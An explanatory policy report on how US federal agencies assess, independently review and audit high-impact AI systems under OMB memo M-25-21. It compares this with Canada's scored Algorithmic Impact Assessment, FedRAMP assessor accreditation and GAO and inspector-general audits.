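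An agency's own test can be far smaller than NIST's, though rarer errors require more cases. A face recognition unit could run closed cases with known answers through its own gallery at its own cutoff, then have its usual analysts judge the leads without knowing which are right. SBA could run an uplift test on old loan files by checking officers' decisions, with and without the software's scores, against what investigators later established. The results would also show how often officers follow a wrong score, which is relevant to SBA's dispute with the inspector general.

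## What an AI impact assessment must contain

After testing a system for a high-impact use, an agency must still decide whether to use it and explain its reasoning in an AI impact assessment before deployment. The agency must also update the assessment periodically. Vought lists seven parts that the assessment must contain but prescribes no form, length or passing score.

A hypothetical system shows how much the parts of an assessment can vary in quality. Suppose a federal agency pays rent support to 400,000 households, some of which hide income. Its officers check 1,000 households a month at random and find hidden income in 40. The agency wants software that scores every household and picks the 1,000 highest scorers for officers to check each month. A test on old files suggests that officers would then find 120 cases a month.

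An official in a hurry could fill in the seven parts like this:

1. **Purpose and expected benefit.** "The tool will modernize fraud detection and improve efficiency."
2. **Data quality and fitness.** "The model uses high-quality agency data."
3. **Potential impacts.** "Minimal. A human makes every final decision."
4. **Reassessment schedule.** "As needed."
5. **Costs.** "Savings will exceed costs."
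6. **Results of independent review.** "Reviewed. No concerns."
7. **Risk acceptance.** A signature.

Several of these entries fall short of what OMB memo M-25-21 requires. But nobody outside the agency has to approve the assessment before launch, so the system could go live anyway.

### Filling in the seven parts properly

Vought wants agencies to back the purpose and benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compare them with the existing process. The rent agency could write that the software will choose which households officers check, that it will not suspend payments, and that it should raise the monthly yield from 40 cases to 120. The limit on its use matters as much as the numbers, because if an office later starts suspending payments on the score alone, anyone with the assessment can see that the use has changed. Qualitative analysis is reasonable for a tool whose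 benefits are hard to count, such as one that makes official letters clearer, but it would let the rent agency avoid comparing its software with random checks.

The entry on data must describe the data the agency used to design, train, test and run the system, how the agency collected and prepared it, and whether it suits the purpose. Where relevant, the entry must also describe what the data contains about groups that discrimination law protects. The rent agency could report that the model learned from 60,000 random checks over five years, that wage records arrive up to four months late, and that staff corrected the files of tenants who won on appeal. Without that correction, the model would learn to repeat the officers' mistakes. Vought also tells agencies to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes." A target variable is what a model learns to predict. The rent agency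 wants to know whether a household hid income, though its files more readily show whether an officer accused the household.

Under potential impacts, the agency must consider privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and the effects of *not* using the AI. Without the software, the rent agency would miss 80 cases a month that it could have found, and officers would check 960 honest households a month instead of 880. But the software would also change which households are checked. Random selection gives every household about a 3 percent chance of a check each year. Suppose the test shows that the software gives honest households that live on seasonal work a 9 percent chance, because their income varies. The agency could respond by limiting repeat checks and continuing to pay the rent during each one. The hurried official's entry about human decisions leaves out this harm, since a family whose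 payments stop for six weeks may lose its home even if the officer finds nothing wrong.

The reassessment entry needs a schedule, a rule for significant modifications, and a procedure for the tests. "Every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model or we change the income rules" would be enough for the first two. For the procedure, the agency could keep checking 100 extra randomly chosen households a month to find fraud that the software misses.

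The cost entry covers direct costs and any expected savings. If officers recover $2,000 per case on average, 80 extra cases a month bring in $1.92 million a year. If the software costs $700,000 a year, and testing, training and the extra random checks cost $300,000, the agency comes out $920,000 ahead. The software must find about 82 cases a month to pay for itself, and the testers can sensibly use that figure as a minimum. Vought does not ask for the costs that fall on tenants, such as a day's wages lost to an interview, so the agency should record those under potential impacts.

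For the independent review, someone in the agency who took no part in development reads the assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. A reviewer might point out, for example, that the test included only 50 households with seasonal work, which makes the 9 percent figure unreliable. The agency must include these comments in the document and share them with the official who accepts the risk, but Vought does not require anyone to answer them. Some agencies have not completed the review. In April 2026 a NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

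Risk acceptance is the signed decision of a named official to use the system despite its remaining risks. Vought asks only for the signature. The signature would mean more if it appeared below a statement such as "I accept that we will check about 880 honest households a month, and that seasonal workers will face more checks than others, on condition that payments continue." Vought tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results. At the rent agency, that person is probably the head of the fraud office. She understands the work better than anyone above her, but she gets the credit if her office finds three times as many cases.

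### Privacy, security and test documents

Agencies already produce other documents about their computer systems, which a program manager may mistake for an AI impact assessment. A privacy impact assessment, which the E-Government Act of 2002 requires for many systems that hold personal information, covers how the agency handles that information. An authorization to operate is a senior official's decision that a computer system is secure enough to run.

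| Document | What the agency examines | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | How often the software, or an officer using it, is wrong | Whether the errors are acceptable |
| Privacy impact assessment | What personal information the agency collects, why, who receives it and how the agency protects it | Whether the scores are accurate or useful |
| Authorization to operate | Whether the remaining security risks are low enough to run the system | Whether the system treats people fairly |
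| AI impact assessment | Whether the expected benefits justify the likely harms and costs | Whether the system is secure enough to run |

The rent software could pass a security review and a privacy review if it ran on a well-protected server and used only wage records that the agency may lawfully hold. It could also pass its test by finding 120 cases a month. An official reading the AI impact assessment might still refuse to launch it if the agency planned to stop rent payments during every check. A fairer version with generous safeguards could have an excellent AI impact assessment but fail the security review because it keeps tenants' bank statements on a poorly protected server. Software that operates a dam's gates could be high-impact without holding anyone's personal information.

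Vought states in a footnote that accepting AI risk "is separate from, and does not supersede" the security authorization. An AI impact assessment should refer to the privacy assessment where relevant but can't replace it. At the EEOC, which enforces laws against job discrimination, staff who want approval for a high-impact AI use submit a detailed impact assessment and a separate testing summary.

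*Office of Personnel Management AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025) requires each of the agency's AI systems to have a security impact assessment and an authorization to operate before deployment. A system that processes personal or sensitive information also needs a short privacy screening and, where applicable, a full privacy impact assessment. If a system breaks the AI rules, the agency's AI governance board may suspend its authorization to operate, which gives the board a practical way to switch the system off. Using the authorization this way fits the promise in the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) that accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government technology "instead of creating new layers of approvals."

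### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada asks its departments to answer set questions and scores their answers. Its directive covers any system "used to make or support an administrative decision" about a client, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025). That is much wider than the American "principal basis" test because it includes tools that only help an official decide.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to control the risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score, *R*, of at most 169. The mitigation answers add up to a score, *M*, of at most 77. The current score is then:

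- *R*, if *M* is less than 80 percent of its maximum;
- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80 percent or more.

A department converts the current score into a percentage, which the Secretariat implies is a share of the 169-point maximum. A score of up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

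The rent software might score as follows. The right-hand column is invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Rent software |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 26 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **96** |

A raw score of 96 is 57 percent of the maximum, which is Level III. A mitigation score of 61 is below 80 percent of 77 (61.6), so the agency gets no deduction and the software stays at Level III. A mitigation score of 62 reduces the current score to 81.6, or 48 percent, which is Level II.

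The score has two advantages over the American document. It lets an outsider compare a rent system with a visa system without reading two long essays by different authors. It also sets the system's level, and the directive fixes the safeguards required at each level, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in the decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance files show a current score of 30 and Level I, for which the directive required no peer review and no notice to clients. An American official who thought a system low-risk would have to argue for a lighter review case by case.

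Results are harder to compare over time because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed its questionnaire, so the same number of points can mean different things in different years. An earlier version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group.

The larger problem is that a department can adjust its answers to reach the level it wants. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online form, displays the score and level and invites people to use it "as many times as you need." Repeated use helps a team that wants to design a safer system, but a team one mitigation point short of a lower level has an obvious incentive to slightly overstate a planned consultation. Departments must be ready to support their answers, which limits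 overstatement if somebody asks for the evidence. The mitigation score also has a limited effect, since a 15 percent deduction can never lower a system by more than one level.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but an unknown answer to a risk question makes the system look safer. If the rent agency could not answer risk questions worth 12 of its 96 points, its raw score would fall to 84, just under 50 percent, and the software would reach Level II with no mitigation.

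The weights also reflect judgments that readers may not notice in the final level. Data carries up to 55 points and impact on people up to 52. A system with the maximum impact score and no points in any other area would get 31 percent, or "moderate impact." Real systems will hardly ever score this way, but the example shows that the level partly measures how complicated the project is. The American document avoids this problem because it has no weights, but each official must then decide how to weigh a wrongly checked family against $920,000.

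Canada times its assessments better than the United States does. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Vought requires only that an agency finish its assessment before deployment, by which time it may already have paid for the software.

### How agencies have set up the work

In 2025, agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21. The plans describe procedures, and in some places only intentions, so they are better evidence of how an agency designed its checks than of how well it carries them out.

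*Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (Kuppa, 2025) is among the more detailed agency plans. The Chief AI Officer's staff first analyze a proposed use with the office requesting it, then review the findings with the department's civil rights, privacy, disability, personnel, data, procurement and legal offices. An Impact Assessment Form records the result and the plan for following the minimum practices. If the requesting office and the Chief AI Officer's staff can't agree, the use does not go ahead. The department keeps the forms in a central repository. Where the Chief AI Officer's staff helped build a system, an outside auditor is supposed to check compliance.

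That last rule addresses a conflict of interest, and Vought does not require it. Another part of the plan is more lenient than Vought. When a check finds that a use breaks the rules, the office has up to three months to fix it before the Chief AI Officer orders it to stop. Kuppa does not say whether the tool keeps running in the meantime, whereas Vought tells agencies to discontinue a noncompliant high-impact use. Labor has had little occasion to use the full procedure. FedScoop reported that by April 2026 its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

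The Department of Homeland Security has over 50 high-impact AI uses. According to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, by early 2025 the department's civil rights office had drafted but not finished a framework for assessing AI risks. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), which compared about 20 agency plans, found that by that autumn DHS had created a department-wide risk management framework that also applied to high-impact AI. DHS described its approach as "risk-based and mission-essential," which gives outsiders little idea of what would make a system fail.

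FedScoop found that the Energy Department had written a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact, and that the Transportation Department tracks its findings, waivers and risk plans in a mandatory database. OPM uses its AI impact assessment to decide whether a use is high-impact, and its governance board reviews each assessment. Labor's form also records the risk category. So an agency that reports completing an "impact assessment" may mean either a screening form for a use judged low-risk or the full seven-part document. Screening every use this way is a good idea because it creates a record of the decisions that exempt systems from the other checks. But a count of completed forms would be a poor measure of how many systems went through all seven parts.

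### Paperwork and signatures

An obvious objection is that agencies are assessing themselves. The office that wants the system usually supplies the facts, a colleague from the same agency reviews them, and the official who signs the assessment may be responsible for the program's results. None of them has much to gain from recording problems. Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that the work "shouldn't be a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy," in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

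DHS's record partly supports that worry. It filled in most of its risk management entries in July, about three months after the deadline. In the entry for a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, DHS marked the appeals requirement as not applicable. Tom Bowman, a colleague of Anex-Ries, thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling. He said it looked as if different people were checking the entries and "not doing the same thing, yet both signing off on it." But this evidence comes from short inventory entries, and the assessments behind them may be better.

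Defenders of the system can reply that a signature makes one person responsible. If the rent software goes wrong, an inspector general knows whom to question. The reviewer's comments must reach the official who signs, so she can't later claim that nobody told her about the seasonal workers. That could make a cautious official read the document carefully and send it back.

The reply is convincing only when the rest of the assessment has substance. An official who signed the hurried version at the start of this section could truthfully say that nothing in it had warned her. Vought also sets no penalty for a bad decision and does not require the signer to explain why she overruled the reviewer. Agencies can make responsibility even less clear by adding signatures. Labor's plan requires both the program and the Chief AI Officer's staff to sign. This gives the staff a useful veto, but Kuppa calls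 the program's signer the "agency coordinator" in one place and the "business owner" in another. If these are different people, it is unclear which of them accepted the risk.

Agencies could make the official's signature more meaningful with little extra work. The official could answer each of the reviewer's comments in writing before signing, and the purpose entry could include a number to compare with later monitoring results. At the rent agency, an official who had signed for 120 cases a month would have to explain why the system yielded only 60.

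## Who counts as an independent assessor

An official who signs an impact assessment relies on the independent reviewer to find what its authors missed. At the rent agency, a reviewer pointed out that the test covered only 50 households with seasonal work. Another reviewer might have missed this, or noticed it and kept quiet. "Independent" can mean at least four things about such a person:

- She did not build the system.
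- She does not report to the people who run it.
- Nobody who gains from a pass pays her.
- She can choose what to examine and publish what she finds.

A reviewer can have some of these kinds of independence but not others. An analyst who had no part in building the rent software may still need the head of the fraud office to approve her promotion. A consulting firm has no boss at the agency but may want its contract renewed. A professor with no other ties to the agency may have signed an agreement that lets it veto her article.

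### What the federal rule requires

Current policy, OMB memorandum M-25-21, requires only that the reviewer be someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development" of the system. The Chief AI Officer sets up the process, and the review must take place before an official accepts the risk. The memorandum does not address who supervises the reviewer, what the reviewer needs to know about AI, or whether the reviewer may publish anything.

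The rule works badly for software that an agency buys. If a vendor did all the development, almost everyone at the agency qualifies as a reviewer, including the manager who picked the product and negotiated the price. She has as much reason to defend the product as the programmers do. A sensible agency would count choosing and configuring a product as part of its development, but Vought doesn't define "development".

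The Biden-era memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also kept the review inside the agency but required more of the reviewer. It assigned the work to the Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board, or an office that already tested and evaluated systems. The reviewer had to examine the impact assessment and the results of real-world testing, and make sure the system worked as intended and its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer has to identify "potential concerns or gaps" in the assessment, but the agency does not have to share the test results, and the reviewer does not have to say whether the system is good enough to launch.

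Vought's memorandum excludes anyone involved in a system's development, while OMB's 2024 memorandum excluded only people "directly involved." But the 2024 memorandum also required an internal authority to oversee regular reviews after launch, and that authority could have no direct part in developing or operating the system. Vought's requires periodic human review without saying who should do it, so the people who run a system may check their own work.

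Neither administration required the assessor to come from outside the agency. Friedler and Selbst note that deference to agency expertise continued after the change of president, and allowing internal reviewers is a good example of that deference.

### How auditors judge independence

Auditors have much more detailed rules. GAO's standards for audits of government programs are known as the Yellow Book. The latest revision, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. GAO's *Independence*, a chapter of the Yellow Book, lists seven threats to independence that auditors should look for. The examples on the right apply them to the rent agency's reviewer.

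| Threat | What could distort her judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | She is negotiating for a job with the software vendor |
| Self-review | Judging her own earlier work | She prepared the data that trained the model |
| Bias | Political, social or other convictions | She believes that most tenants cheat |
| Familiarity | A close or long relationship | She is married to the head of the fraud office |
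| Undue influence | Outside pressure | The fraud office gives her one day to finish |
| Management participation | Acting as a manager of the program | She votes on which systems to launch |
| Structural | Her place in the organization | She reports to the head of the fraud office |

M-25-21 would clearly disqualify her only in the self-review example. The four kinds of independence listed earlier are also not enough to rule out bias or familiarity. For example, an outsider with no boss or client at the agency could still be married to the head of the fraud office.

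GAO distinguishes independence of mind, which means that an auditor actually judges objectively, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable and informed outsider would trust the auditor's objectivity. GAO asks its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. GAO gives the example that someone enrolled in a small business loan program should not audit that program.

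These standards bind auditors, and Vought does not apply them to AI reviewers. GAO considers internal auditors independent when they report inside their organization, if the head of the audit team meets several conditions. That person must answer to the agency's head, its deputy head or those charged with governance, must sit outside the management of the unit under audit, and must be free enough from pressure to report findings without fear of reprisal.

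An agency could adopt the same arrangement for AI reviews at little cost. Vought already requires large agencies to have an AI governance board chaired at the deputy secretary level. If reviewers reported to the chair, the head of the fraud office could not write their performance appraisals.

### The possible assessors compared

The table below applies the four kinds of independence to eight possible assessors. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a particular contract or statute could change some of them.

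| Assessor | Did not build the system | Does not report to those who run it | Not paid by those who gain from a pass | Free to choose scope and publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency colleague | Yes, under M-25-21 | Often no | No, the agency pays her salary | No |
| Chief AI Officer's staff | Not always | Usually, but they share the agency's leaders | No, and the office must promote AI | Some choice of scope, little over publication |
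| Another agency | Usually | Yes | Depends on who funds the work | Depends on the agreement |
| National laboratory | Usually | Yes, unless its parent department runs the system | Depends on who funds the work | Depends on the agreement |
| Contractor | Depends on its other work | Outside the agency, but takes instructions from it | No | Rarely |
| Accredited private assessor, as in FedRAMP | Yes | Yes | No, the vendor pays | No, the program sets the scope |
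| Inspector general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| GAO | Yes | Yes | Yes, Congress funds it | Largely, though Congress requests much of its work |

Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are the most independent assessors, but they cannot review every system that agencies launch. They choose a few subjects to examine, and usually review a system only after an agency has started using it.

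It would be a mistake for an agency to ask its inspector general's office to supply the reviewer, even though that office is technically inside the agency. When managers will use a piece of work as their main basis for an important decision, GAO treats that work as a management responsibility, and no safeguard can remove the resulting conflict. If the inspector general's staff had told the head of the fraud office that the assessment was sound, they could hardly audit her decision a year later.

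Most of the other assessors in the table cannot serve as the required reviewer because they are not "within the agency." Under the definition Vought uses, even a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is not part of an agency. M-25-21 does not forbid extra checks, so a department could still hire such a laboratory to run tests or write a second review, in addition to the required review by a colleague inside the department.

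### A working model from cloud security

The federal government already approves outside assessors in a related field, cloud security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, meaning software and storage that agencies use over the internet. A company seeking FedRAMP certification normally hires an assessor to examine its service, and FedRAMP accepts assessments only from firms it recognizes.

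A firm that wants recognition first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body. A2LA's listed requirements include ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, and a set of rules specific to FedRAMP. Under the procedure in FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, A2LA judges the firm's competence and makes a recommendation, which FedRAMP approves or rejects.

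Keeping recognition takes continuing work. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), an assessor must:

- pass an A2LA check every year and a full reassessment every two years;
- complete at least two assessments every two years;
- staff each assessment with people who meet the qualifications for their roles, or FedRAMP treats the work as invalid;
- report foreign interests every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours;
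- wait two years after advising on a cloud service before assessing that service.

A firm that fails an A2LA check has 75 days to correct the problems. If it takes longer, FedRAMP publicly marks the firm as "In Remediation." A firm that loses its recognition twice can never get it back. M-25-21 has no comparable rules for the colleague who reviews an AI impact assessment.

FedRAMP is weaker on financial independence because the cloud company chooses and pays its assessor. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that this arrangement saves taxpayers money and lets the supply of assessors grow with demand, without FedRAMP having to run a large assessment organization. But an assessor may lose business if it becomes known for giving clients failing assessments.

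The main restraint is the threat of losing recognition. Suppose an assessor has 20 clients, each paying $200,000 a year. If it passes one client's weak product to keep that client, it protects $200,000 of income but risks all $4 million. Counting only one year's income, the assessor loses money on average if the chance of getting caught and losing recognition is above 5 percent. If a single client supplies half of the firm's income, that chance has to be above 50 percent. The break-even chance equals the client's share of the firm's income, which helps explain why GAO lists "undue dependence" on one client as a threat. FedRAMP's recognition rules put no limit on that share.

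The two-year wait applies only to the same cloud service, so a firm could advise a company on its email product and assess its storage product a month later. FedRAMP also lets assessors offer advice during an assessment, but tells them to keep enough distance to challenge the company's claims and report disagreements plainly.

Somebody therefore has to check the assessors' work, and Congress and OMB have moved in that direction. A 2011 memorandum built FedRAMP around outside firms known as third-party assessment organizations. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the FedRAMP Authorization Act and a later OMB memorandum, M-24-15, made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessing cloud services, while allowing it to use independent assessors to validate companies' materials. But FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that on an older path to certification that still exists, agencies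 usually rely on the assessor to oversee the assessment for them. The agency then gets most of its advice about the cloud company from a firm that the company pays.

Anyone can look up the recognized assessors in the FedRAMP Marketplace, an online catalog. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) requires each assessor to publish a description of itself, its contact details and its services in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. Assessors may add customer references, but the list of what to include covers only "positive attestations". A buyer can confirm that a firm is in good standing, but the required information doesn't show how often its assessments missed a serious flaw. There is a separate dispute over whether AI reviewers should also be named publicly.

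Several organizations and individuals who commented on the draft of M-24-10 asked OMB to run its AI requirements through security programs such as FedRAMP. OMB refused. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to the comments, gives the example of a tool that summarizes text. Testing the tool on news articles is very different from testing it on veterans' applications for benefits, so one certificate could not cover both.

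That is a good reason not to share one agency's results with every other agency, but a much weaker reason not to accredit the assessors. An accreditor could check that a firm knows how to measure error rates, draws its own samples and has not recently advised the vendor. The firm could then test the summarizer separately at each agency. Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. FedRAMP's assessors check a service against published security rules, but OMB has not set acceptable error rates for AI, so two competent firms could examine the same rent software and reach opposite conclusions.

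### Three hard cases

Suppose the rent agency's reviewer works for a deputy who has promised Congress that the software will launch in June. She satisfies M-25-21 because she took no part in development, but an auditor in her position would face both structural and undue influence threats. The current rule gives her some protection. The agency must keep her comments in the file and show them to the official who accepts the risk, so her boss can't lawfully remove them. But he can let her know what he expects before she writes them, and the file will then contain only minor comments. She would be better protected if someone outside his office chose her for the job and wrote her appraisal.

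A contractor that also sells AI to the agency may have a conflict of interest. It can't be the official reviewer, but it could run the tests and draft comments for an employee to sign. If it built the rent software, it would be judging its own work. If it sells a competing product, it has a reason to fail the software. If it sells the agency an unrelated product, such as a chatbot, it has a reason to keep the customer happy. FedRAMP's two-year wait would not cover the last two conflicts, because neither involves advice on the system under review. The agency could ask bidders to list everything they sell or hope to sell to it, and exclude firms with too much at stake. In a small market, that might rule out most of the firms that know the subject.

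The last case is an outsider, such as a university researcher, who has no conflicts of interest but can see only the agency's public description of the software. She might notice that the description mentions no appeals, but she could not find out that seasonal workers face three times as many checks as other households. GAO counts access to records and officials among the protections that make an audit organization independent, since an agency that controls the evidence can influence the conclusion.

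Partial access can be worse than none if readers don't know how limited it was. Suppose an agency gives a researcher 200 case files that its staff picked. She may work carefully and report the error rate honestly, but that rate describes only those files. GAO treats outside interference in an auditor's choice of transactions to examine as a threat to independence. The researcher should draw the sample herself, or at least say prominently that the agency drew it.

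### In-house or outside review

Agencies have good reasons to keep reviews in-house. The rent agency's employees may already be allowed to see the wage records and family details in its files, while an outsider might have to wait months for a data agreement and a background check. An employee can also start immediately and ask follow-up questions later. She knows that wage records arrive up to four months late, and she may remember that the agency changed its income rules halfway through the period the test covered. An outside statistician could miss both facts and produce a precise but useless error rate.

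The best argument for outside review is that outsiders can report unwelcome findings more easily. An insider who thinks the software should not launch has to tell colleagues she will work with for years, possibly after the agency has spent millions of dollars on it. An outside assessor risks losing one client at most, and GAO and inspectors general have no client to lose. Outsiders who review many agencies can also recognize a common problem that looks like bad luck to any one agency.

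It would make sense to use both in-house and outside assessors, but not for every system. An in-house reviewer who reports to the deputy head is probably enough for a tool that removes personal information from documents. Software that decides whose payments to suspend or whom to detain should have an outside test before launch, with agency staff available to explain the data. The agency should pay for that test itself and promise in the contract that the assessor may publish the results, except for personal or security-sensitive details. Letting the vendor pay would save the agency little, because the vendor could add the cost to its price.

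### Are there enough assessors?

The best-known evidence of a shortage comes from late 2024. M-24-10 gave agencies until December 1 of that year to meet the minimum practices, but OMB could grant each use one extension of up to a year. *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), from the CIO Council, the OMB-led council of federal technology chiefs, reports that 206 rights- or safety-impacting uses had received extensions. Agencies had reported 227 such uses by December 16, so about nine in ten had extra time. The council's *AI in Action* page nevertheless described the extensions as granted "in select cases."

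The share may have been lower in the final count. By January 23, 2025, agencies had reported 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, according to the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

The practices for which agencies most often requested more time included independent evaluation, mitigating emerging risks, and completing impact assessments. The CIO Council does not say why. Agencies may have had nobody qualified to do the evaluation, started late, or waited months for documents from a vendor. OMB considered the agencies' explanations, their plans for managing the risks in the meantime, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

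Other figures from the same date suggest that a lack of evaluators was not the main obstacle for most of these uses. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that agencies had completed independent evaluations for more than 70 percent of their rights- or safety-impacting uses. If that percentage refers to the same 227 uses, at most 68 lacked an evaluation, so at least 138 of the 206 extensions went to uses that already had one. Agencies would have needed those 138 extensions for some other reason.

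Those evaluations were internal, so the figures are also little help in estimating the supply of outside assessors. For a rough sense of scale, GovRAMP, which runs a similar program for state and local governments, lists 31 accredited security assessors. If those firms had to examine the roughly 430 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventory, each would have about 14. That might be manageable, but the firms are accredited to inspect computer security, and many would have to hire people who can measure whether a fraud score treats seasonal workers fairly.

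The extensions would have run out by December 2025. Vought replaced M-24-10 about four months after they began, and the new deadline of April 2026 gave agencies more time than any extension had.

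## What outside audits have found

In 2026, outside auditors examined AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Defense Department. They mostly found missing records, unfinished policies and overdue risk assessments. They learned much less about how often the systems make mistakes. An audit usually checks whether an agency followed the rules, and if the agency kept poor records, the auditors have little else to measure.

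### What starts an audit

Many GAO audits begin with a request from a member of Congress. Representatives Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the IRS. A provision in a Senate report on a defense bill led to GAO's October report on the Defense Department, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*.

Inspectors general choose more of their own subjects. The IRS's own watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), conducts some reviews that the law requires and others that it chooses itself, according to its yearly plan (TIGTA, 2025). It considers requests from Congress, referrals from its investigators, its earlier findings, and suggestions from IRS and Treasury leaders.

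Auditors tend to choose subjects where someone already suspects a problem or a lot of money is at stake. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but because the selection isn't random, the audited agencies may be worse than average, and a harmful system that attracts no complaints could go unnoticed for years.

Audits are also slow. GAO worked on the IRS audit from April 2024 to March 2026. The defense audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An agency can replace a system, or the model inside it, in much less time.

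### The standards auditors use

Auditors need criteria, which are stated standards to compare an agency against. For high-impact AI, the obvious choice is M-25-21, because agencies must follow it. Auditors can also use an agency's own policies, a statute or a set of good practices.

GAO published its own set of good practices in 2021, the AI Accountability Framework. It first held a forum with experts from the government, industry and nonprofit groups, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*. The framework has four principles:

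- **Governance.** Managers set goals, assign responsibility and oversee the system.
- **Data.** The data are reliable, suitable and representative.
- **Performance.** The system produces results that fit the program's objectives.
- **Monitoring.** The agency keeps checking that the system is reliable and still useful.

Each principle has several key practices. INTOSAI, the international organization of national audit offices, notes that every practice comes with questions and procedures for auditors. To check the data behind the rent agency's software, an auditor would therefore ask where the wage records came from, how the agency checked them, and which document shows the result.

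GAO has used the framework to audit the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity. The department had fully implemented four of 11 key practices, implemented five to varying degrees and not implemented the other two, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. Officials had not documented the sources of the data used for a capability that detects personal information, or assessed whether the data were reliable.

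GAO based the 36 percent on management practices, not the tool's performance, so the tool might still detect nearly all the personal information it should. But without knowing where the data came from, the department would struggle to explain why anyone should expect it to.

Agencies don't have to follow GAO's framework. In testimony about the Department of Veterans Affairs, GAO said that agencies "can use" it as they select and run AI systems. Falling short of the framework therefore means missing a standard of good practice, whereas skipping an impact assessment for a high-impact use breaks OMB's policy. Auditors often use both kinds of criteria in one report. For the IRS inventory, GAO used federal law, an executive order, government-wide guidance, the IRS's own policy, standards for internal control and leading practices for AI accountability.

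The criteria can also change during an audit. When GAO began its IRS audit, M-24-10 was a few days old. By the end, President Trump had revoked the order behind it, Vought had replaced the memo, and the IRS had rewritten its own AI policy twice. The definition of a reportable use also changed. Agencies had to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024, so an agency's inventory could shrink even if the agency had switched nothing off.

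### Getting the records

Federal law entitles GAO to agency records. If an agency refuses, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can send a written demand and eventually sue. Inspectors general have a right to their own agencies' records and can subpoena documents from contractors.

In practice, auditors rely heavily on the people they are auditing. Staff have to find the files, explain the abbreviations in them, and mention spreadsheets that nobody outside the office knows about. If staff don't help, GAO can sue, but lawsuits are slow and it seldom files them.

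Agencies withheld records from GAO during its September 2026 review of data access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and GAO could not check what those records would have shown. An agency may have a lawful reason to withhold records, such as pending litigation, or it may want to avoid embarrassment, so the fact that records are missing does not establish whether there was misconduct.

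Even an agency that cooperates fully can't give auditors information it doesn't have. Bot Mutiny reports that in GAO's defense audit, the Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An auditor could read every Air Force file on such a model without learning what data the company trained it on. The best time to fix this is before the agency signs the contract, when it can still insist on access for auditors.

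### The agency's reply and the follow-up

Auditors normally send the agency a draft before they publish. The agency can correct mistakes and say whether it agrees with each recommendation. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations in GAO's March audit and sent technical comments, which GAO used where it thought them appropriate.

Audit recommendations do not bind an agency, even if it agrees with them. After a GAO audit, the agency must report to Congress within 180 days on what it has done in response. GAO expected the IRS to report in the fall of 2026 and listed the recommendations as open in the meantime.

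Inspectors general distinguish between "resolved" and "closed" recommendations. In an evaluation of the military's central AI office, the Defense Department's inspector general calls a recommendation resolved once managers have agreed to it or proposed something that would fix the problem. It becomes closed only when the inspector general has verified the fix. A resolved recommendation may therefore concern a problem that hasn't improved since the audit.

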